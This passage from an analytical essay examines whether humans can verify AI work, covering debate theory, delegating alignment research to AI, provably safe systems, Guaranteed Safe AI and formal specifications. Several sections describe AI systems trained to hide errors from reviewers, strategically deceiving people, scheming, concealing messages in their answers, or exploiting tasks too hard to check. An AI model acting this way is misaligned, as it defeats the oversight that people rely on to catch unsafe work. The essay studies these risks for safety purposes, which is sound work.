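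This is encouraging, but reversals are only a rough measure of mistakes. A company reverses a change when somebody notices a problem and thinks it serious enough. Subtle bugs may remain, and if reviewers have less time for each change, they may notice fewer of them. Even if the rate of mistakes is unchanged, doubling the number of changes doubles the number of mistakes to find.

People checking an AI system's work sometimes mark correct answers wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested AI models on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a leading expert up to about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 final answers right, at an average cost of less than three dollars. The graders had first marked several of these answers wrong because they did not match the human solutions, but closer inspection showed that the errors were in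 the human solutions.

Anyone who had treated the human solutions as final would have underrated the model. The disagreements showed the researchers where to look again. If the model had made the same mistake as the human author, the answers would have matched and nobody would have had a reason to look again.

Mathematical checks can expose errors without a reference solution. Aryal had Claude Code write all the software for the proof measurements, then tested the results against theorems that any correct measurement must satisfy. One test initially failed for more than half of the Mathlib proofs to which it applied, which meant the software had to be wrong. Examining a counterexample revealed two bugs without Aryal having to read the code line by line.

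### Comparing the experiments with the theory

The experiments support one of the main lessons of interactive proofs, that a prover must not be able to predict the verifier's questions. Wen's reviewers were predictable because they tended to write simple tests, and training a model for their approval produced wrong programs that passed those tests. Kirchner's verifier improved over time partly because it kept learning from new attempts to fool it.

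The theory of debate also predicts that a checker gains a lot when someone points out the step that may be wrong. Experiments with critiques support this, but the theorems assume an honest debater who plays well, while real critics miss flaws and sometimes invent them. Reviewers therefore have to spend time on false alarms, which the theorems leave out.

The experiments conflict most clearly with the debate theorems' assumption that the judge answers correctly. In the 2013 survey, some mathematicians still accepted an argument after hearing exactly what other experts thought was wrong with it. A debate could have led them to the disputed step without settling the disagreement. For such questions, there may be no single human judgement for the protocol to use.

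Repetition also helps less with human judges than it does in the theory. If each of three judges had an independent 5% chance of error, a majority would be wrong only about 0.7% of the time. This calculation holds for interactive proofs because each repetition uses fresh random choices. Human judges may share a standard or miss the same well-hidden error, in which case adding more judges makes the verdict look more certain than it is.

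Complexity theory measures a checker's work by the number of bits it reads or steps it takes, but a person's work also depends on how clearly the argument is explained. Kirchner's reviewers made more mistakes on solutions that training had made harder to follow, and the First Proof referees had to look hardest at the steps that the AI systems had explained least. A short argument that glosses over its main difficulty can take longer to check than a long one that explains it.

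The guarantees also differ, because the sum-check theorem limits the chance of error for every false claim, including the one a cheating prover would choose, while an experiment gives only an average over the errors in its sample. The judges of the Open Proof Corpus may have missed only 5% to 8% of the errors that models made by accident, but models trained to hide their errors could get a much larger share past the same judges. Kirchner's and Wen's experiments show that such training works against people doing fairly simple tasks in little time. None of the experiments here tested it on research mathematicians who have weeks to read a proof.

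## Arguments that assume humans can verify what AI produces

Several arguments in AI safety depend on people verifying work they could not have produced themselves. One is that people can safely hand research over to AI systems because judging research is easier than doing it. Another is that an AI system should be allowed to act only after a simple program has checked its proof that the action is safe. A third is that machines can check the answers as long as people check the questions. These arguments rely on different meanings of "human-provable", and all three are more convincing about what people could verify than about what busy reviewers will verify.

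### Is judging research easier than doing it?

Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk to other AI researchers, defended the general principle that evaluating something is easier than generating it. Spectators can tell who is winning a match without being able to play that well, and customers can choose a smartphone without being able to build one. A programmer who hears that a particular line contains a bug can confirm it much faster than they could have found it. Paul Christiano has made the same claim about nearly every field of research and development. As an argument for delegation, it goes roughly like this:

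1. Judging a piece of research is easier than producing it.
2. People can therefore judge some research that they could not have produced, including research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend.
3. If an AI system's research is bad, people will notice and reject it.
4. So people can safely delegate the research to AI systems.

The argument starts from the claim that judging a proposal is easier than writing one, but it needs people to be good at judging. Judging a proposal might take a tenth of the effort of writing it and still be more than anyone can manage.

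Leike did not think people could do all of this judging alone, and described a series of levels. Level one contains the tasks people can judge reliably by themselves. Level two adds tasks they can judge with help from an AI assistant trained only on level-one tasks. For example, people may be unable to find every bug in a large program, but an assistant can point out possible bugs for them to confirm. For alignment research, level two would give people all the work that has no flaw they could confirm if someone pointed it out.

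This is close to the interactive reading, in which a limited checker questions a stronger system, but the guarantee is much weaker. No theorem limits how often the assistant will miss a flaw, and people may not recognise some flaws even after hearing about them. Leike also thought it was hard to know which level a task belongs to. A system might notice that a task is too hard for people to check and conclude that it can do whatever it likes.

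### What the comparison with NP supports

Leike's example from computer science was the belief that NP is larger than P, which would mean that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not to find. This supports the principle, but only for a particular kind of problem.

Suppose someone multiplies two secret 300-digit primes and announces that the product has exactly two prime factors. Making such a number is easy, but a person who sees only the product may have no practical way to confirm the claim, so evaluating is harder than generating. If the maker also reveals the two primes, evaluating becomes easy. The definition of NP assumes that the checker gets evidence that makes checking quick, so the comparison with NP applies only when the producer can supply such evidence.

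How easily humans can verify a claim also depends on whether the claim is that something exists or that nothing does. An input that makes a program fail is good evidence of a bug, but showing that the program has no bugs requires covering every input. Even for inputs up to a fixed length, most complexity theorists doubt that claims like this always have short, easily checked evidence. "This research has no serious flaw" is also a claim that something does not exist. An AI critic that finds fifty real mistakes has improved the work, but has not shown that no others remain.

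Finally, a problem in NP comes with an exact test of whether a proposed solution is correct, but nobody has such a test for whether an experiment on current models provides evidence about future ones.

*Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, by Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, makes the principle precise for computer programs by giving an exact sense in which discovering true claims about a program is harder than checking claims supplied by someone else. Rice's theorem, from 1953, says that no procedure can always decide correctly whether an arbitrary program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or all lack it. The paper proves a version of this theorem that covers both discovering and checking, so even checking cannot be done perfectly for all programs.

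Alfonseca and colleagues have used the same theorem to reach a pessimistic conclusion. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, disputes their paper and traces the core of their argument to Rice's theorem. The theorem rules out a method that judges every possible program, but people could still run only programs written so that they can prove what they need to know about them.

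### Programs that obviously stop

The alignment researcher John Wentworth disputed the principle itself in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. It is easy to write a program that halts, such as one that prints "hello" and ends, but deciding whether an arbitrary program halts can be extremely hard.

Christiano replied that the person doing the checking can reject anything that is too hard to judge. Someone who asks for a program that halts might receive one that searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic. That program halts only if Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, so judging it means settling a deep question in logic, but the person can send it back and ask for another. Christiano compared this to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. If the pile is 6.000001 inches tall, the person can ask for more sand instead of finding a better ruler.

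This works for honest suppliers, but Wentworth answered that a dishonest one would look for a program that seems certain to halt and doesn't. Christiano expected that someone else could then point out the trick and the evaluator would see it. He said a convincing counterexample would be software with a security hole that is hard to confirm even after someone has described it. Wentworth thought people would usually fail to notice such cases, so not having seen any is weak evidence that they are rare.

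Both are partly right. People confirm bug reports all the time, and a working attack on a program is hard to dispute, but arguments in ordinary language are different. In the 2013 survey of mathematicians, most of those who had accepted a doubtful calculus proof still accepted it after reading the objection. That is closer to what Christiano asked for, although the mathematicians may have had different standards and not been fooled.

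Christiano also thought that the length of the evaluation matters. Fooling the reviewer is obviously easier than doing good work when the evaluation is short, but he expected good work to become the easier option fairly quickly when the evaluation is long and includes well-informed critics. The experiment in which training made wrong answers more persuasive gave reviewers at most ten minutes, so it supports the claim about short evaluations but does not test his expectation about long ones.

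### One property is enough to block delegation

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth traced much of his disagreement with Christiano about AI to whether verification is generally easy. If it is, he wrote, delegation is "fundamentally viable". In the discussion that followed, he argued that delegating alignment fails if even one property of a system is both necessary for people's survival and hard to verify. His candidates included whether the system is strategically deceiving people, whether it will build another AI, and whether, in unfamiliar situations, it will keep using words like "human" and "dead" as we do.

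The objection doesn't depend on verification usually being hard, because even if people can easily check a thousand properties of a system, that doesn't help with one they can't check. Everyday examples are weak evidence for the same reason. A customer who misses a minor defect when choosing a phone still has a useful phone.

Christiano's reply still applies in principle, because people can reject any system whose important properties they can't verify. If no system passes, they lose the benefits of delegation but come to no harm. In practice, companies would have to turn down a system that is valuable, looks good and has passed every test anyone could devise. The reply therefore depends on a prediction that they will do so, which complexity theory does not support.

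Leike has distinguished a strong version of the principle from a weaker one. The strong version is that people will be able to tell good alignment proposals from bad ones, or at least never accept a bad one. He considered this unlikely. The weaker version is that people with AI assistance are better at evaluating proposals than at writing them with the same assistance. This seems much more plausible, but it again only compares two abilities. To conclude that delegation is safe, we also need to know how often the assisted reviewers accept a bad proposal.

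### Handing over alignment research

Leike, now at Anthropic, restated the case in January 2026 in *Alignment is not solved*. He argued that aligning a superintelligence directly may be extremely difficult, but that people only need to build an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves. In his view, they will be able to read and understand its work because alignment research is their own field. He added that if people could in principle work out how to align a superintelligence, an AI researcher of human ability could too.

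He also pointed out that progress in several areas of alignment can be measured. For example, one AI system can try to provoke bad behaviour from another while a third scores the results. But he conceded that his team had made little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", which have no clear test of success, despite working on them for much of 2025.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) provides some evidence about the measurable part. It had AI systems work on ten known failures and compared them with 28 people experienced in technical AI safety. It found that AI systems can mitigate failures of this kind. However, the paper warns that this result may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, and that its tests are only proxies for how a model behaves in use.

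*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that this hard-to-supervise part could make the whole plan fail, even if the AIs doing the research are not trying to sabotage it. Someone eventually has to estimate how likely it is that the next model is secretly pursuing its own goals. Testing this directly would mean giving the model a chance to do serious harm, which is too dangerous, so people have to judge what safer experiments imply and then combine the results.

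Evidence from several papers is hard to combine because the papers may share assumptions. Suppose researchers initially think a new model is equally likely to be safe or scheming. They then get ten favourable papers, each reporting a result that is twice as likely if the model is safe. If the papers are independent, the odds become 1,024 to 1 in favour of safety. But if all ten rely on the same assumption about how models work, they may together provide no more evidence than one paper. The odds are then only 2 to 1, which leaves a one in three chance that the model is scheming. A reviewer who treated the papers as independent would therefore be far too confident that the model is safe, even after checking every paper and finding no mistakes.

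People make such mistakes without AI too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in an ether that carried light waves, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect more trouble from AI research. Copies of one model tend to share mistakes, and training for human approval leaves behind the errors that people are worst at noticing. The mistakes may also be strange. For example, an AI doing research might name a file "scheming_test.py" where the model under test can see it, which would reveal the test. Finally, physicists had time to correct their mistake about the ether, but releasing a misaligned superintelligence might not leave time for a second attempt.

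Leike suggested asking models to replicate the most interesting results many times. This would catch accidents, such as a lucky random seed or a mistyped number, but ten copies of a model may all misinterpret a result in the same way. A reader of his post also worried that even routine work is full of small judgements about what to plot and which patterns to mention, so it is hard to separate out the fuzzy tasks for people to check.

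The claim that people "will be able to read and understand" the work is also about ability, and it may well be true of any one report. But if a team can carefully review ten reports a week and its AI researchers write a thousand, 99% of them will go without careful review. Bowkis and colleagues note that reviewers may then feel pressure to read faster, and so miss more.

Researchers can at least measure which errors reviewers catch. In a 2023 talk, Leike proposed taking a real answer, inserting a subtle flaw, and showing reviewers either version, with or without an AI assistant. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a similar test on a collection of papers, in which one team hides errors and another tries to find them. Such tests would give an error rate for reviewers as they really work, but only for flaws that someone thought to insert.

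### Safety proofs from an untrusted AI

A formal proof does not have to persuade anyone, which makes it attractive as a way of dealing with an AI system that might be deceptive. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that this is the only path to controlling AI more capable than people. Their argument has roughly five steps:

1. However intelligent a system is, it cannot prove something false from true axioms.
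2. A simple program that people trust can check any formal proof.
3. People can write a specification that says what safety requires.
4. Secure hardware can block any program or action that does not come with a proof that it meets the specification.
5. So people can safely use an AI system that they do not trust.

This needs only the tool-assisted reading. The AI system may write the code and the proof, but people keep control of the checker. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a checker for the Metamath language that is only 300 lines long. A person could read it in five hours at a line a minute.

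The soundness bugs of 2026 show that the first two steps need some care, because a faulty checker can accept a false proof. But this part of the argument has held up best. In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro thought the hard steps were getting AI to write the code and the proofs, and AI has since become extremely good at proving things. The main doubts are now about the specification and the hardware.

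Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that only proof is enough. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement has a proof from given axioms if it is true in every structure that satisfies them. They infer that if a computer's safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a sufficiently powerful AI may find.

The inference does not hold in general. If a statement has no proof, the theorem guarantees only that it fails in some structure, which may not be the one we care about. For example, Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, but that is no reason to expect a contradiction. The problem does not arise for real computers, because they have finitely many states. If a fully described machine can never reach a bad state, one could prove it by checking every state.

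That proof exists in principle but may be far too long to write. A single kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, a number with 2,467 digits. There is often a much shorter proof, but nothing guarantees one. So when nobody has a proof that a system is safe, we can't use the completeness theorem to determine whether this is because the system is unsafe, because the shortest proof is enormous, or because nobody has found it yet.

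### Proofs about the physical world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a broader family of approaches. Nora Ammann, a co-author, summarises the design in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. The design combines a world model, which describes the effects of an AI system's output; a safety specification, which defines acceptable outcomes; and a verifier, which checks that the output meets the specification according to the world model.

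The guarantee is therefore about the model. Andrew Dickson, a critic Ammann quotes, gives the example of the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Engineers had a formal guarantee that its onboard software would not fail because of bugs in the code, but no guarantee that the landing would succeed, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the computer.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing software, makes a similar objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. In his view, a world model only moves the problem, because someone then has to show that the model matches reality. He also argues that neural networks with billions of parameters are far too large for verification tools to analyze usefully. Ammann largely agrees about the networks, but replies that the approach treats the AI system as untrusted and checks its output, without trying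 to prove anything about the networks themselves.

Ammann's main defence is that a model can be correct without being exact. A model of a machine might consist only of the claim that its temperature stays below 50 degrees. If the claim is true, engineers can rely on it without knowing the exact temperature. A model is a sound overapproximation if it covers everything that can really happen, even if it also covers some things that can't. Anything that is safe in every case the model covers is also safe in reality.

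Tegmark and Omohundro wanted DNA synthesis machines to require proofs of safety. Dickson thought that predicting whether a virus is dangerous would take a simulation of an entire human body, and Hatfield-Dodds said that the proposal would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Ammann answers that it would be enough to check whether any of the virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell, and refuse to make the virus if so. This check doesn't require predicting the illness, but it would also block some useful gene therapies.

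But the check is sound only for the harms it covers. A virus that destroys rice or wheat could cause a famine without entering a human cell. One could add crops to the model, and then other harms as people think of them, but no proof can show that the list is complete.

Omohundro's defence is different: design systems so that people can verify them. In a comment on Ammann's post, he explains that a biosafety board would list the permitted DNA sequences, and a "gatekeeper" between the AI system and the machine would refuse all others. He and Tegmark never meant a program to work out which sequences are safe, so the proof only has to show that the machine never makes a sequence that is not on the list.

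This is an improvement for the same reason that it helps to ask for a program that obviously halts. A computer can compare a sequence with a list, whereas nobody knows how to define "harmless to humans" in terms of DNA. The board still has to answer the biological question of what belongs on the list, using ordinary scientific evidence, but it can do so slowly and in advance, without relying on the AI system. People also need some assurance that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. Ammann proposes cryptographic identification and tamper-resistant hardware for this, and those also have to work.

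Ammann limits the approach to areas that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and does not think it suits chatbots. To stop a system from hiding messages in its answers, Ammann proposes requiring a proof that each answer is the only correct one. A system asked for the smallest prime factor of 8,051 can reply "83" or decline, so its choice conveys at most one bit of information. But there are many acceptable ways to write a business plan or a computer program, so the rule excludes much of what people want from AI.

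In a reply to Ammann, Hatfield-Dodds called the agenda "vaporware" and complained that its advocates describe narrow, well-understood areas when asked whether it is feasible, and powerful general AI when asked why it matters. Others thought this unfair, since the 2024 paper was less than a year old and several projects already had funding. Hatfield-Dodds also remarked that nobody with a real guarantee would need Ammann's proposed monitor, which watches the system in operation and switches to a safer backup if the model's predictions fail. This is a fair objection to the word "guaranteed", but it seems wrong to me as an objection to the monitor, since the guarantee holds only while the model is accurate and a monitor can test this.

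### Checking only the question

The more recent *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) argues that people have less to check. A theorem can be short even when its proof is very long, and a kernel can check the proof, so a person has to check only that the formal statement says what they meant. Miranda adds that most of what people care about, even love, can be expressed mathematically. If so, people can oversee AI mostly by asking the right question.

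Checking the proof requires only the tool-assisted reading of "human-provable", but checking the question requires real people who can read a statement and its definitions and judge them correctly. How hard this is for them depends on the claim.

Fermat's Last Theorem, Miranda's own example, suits the argument well because people can check its one-line formal statement and leave the 13 million lines of proof to the kernels. The argument is weaker for theorems whose statements need thousands of lines of new definitions.

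Software is harder to verify. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have an AI system prove its code correct than have people review it. Such proofs used to be impractical. For example, proving the 8,700 lines of code in seL4, an operating-system core, correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Kleppmann expects AI to do most of that work, leaving people with the problem of writing the right specification.

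Tegmark and Omohundro call it quite easy to write a specification that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. A computer that locks everyone out would meet this specification, so it should also require that people with valid credentials can get in. It would also allow access to a thief with a stolen password, because the password is a valid credential. Somebody has to decide whether "access" includes removing the disk or working out secrets from how long operations take. A security expert can settle most of these points in a few pages, which is far less work than reviewing all the code. The argument therefore largely holds for software, as long as the expert thinks of the attacks that matter.

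Suppose an AI system plans a rota of power cuts for a city during a heatwave, and someone asks whether the plan is safe for people. A formal version of the question might be whether, according to a certain world model, the chance of the plan causing a death is below one in 10,000. A kernel could check a proof that it is. But a person would have to judge whether the model is right about which residents rely on medical equipment at home, how hot their flats will get, and whether they will leave when told to. Most of the difficulty is in that judgment, which people can make only by finding out about the city.

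An AI system could write the world model, but people would then have to verify the model. Ammann wants AI to help experts write such models, and warns against automating the job completely, because the model might then contain the AI system's mistakes or deceptions.

Even if Miranda is right that a formal language could express what we mean by safety or love, it could also express many wrong definitions, and people would still have to tell them from the right one. Miranda also considers whether Gödel's theorems might not apply if reality is continuous. Continuity wouldn't remove the limits they set, because the theorems are about formal systems, and a Lean proof about a continuous world is still a finite string of symbols.

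Miranda sees OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture as a sign that expert review will not keep up with AI. Review did keep up in that case, because nine mathematicians checked the argument, but few results will get so much attention. Review of specifications could fall behind too. Kleppmann looks forward to a time when nobody needs to look at AI-written code, and Miranda accepts that shallow reading would still be dangerous, because people have to understand the statement, its definitions and its assumptions. These are shorter than the whole proof, but a reviewer with many specifications to approve on a deadline may not read them either.

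For the power cuts, the engineers could ask for a proof of a narrower claim, such as that the plan never overloads a substation. They understand substations well enough to check that claim and the model behind it. People who know the city would still have to judge whether the plan is safe for its residents, and somebody should be able to stop the plan if the model is wrong. The proof would be useful as long as nobody who sees the plan marked "verified" assumes that the residents' safety was proved too.
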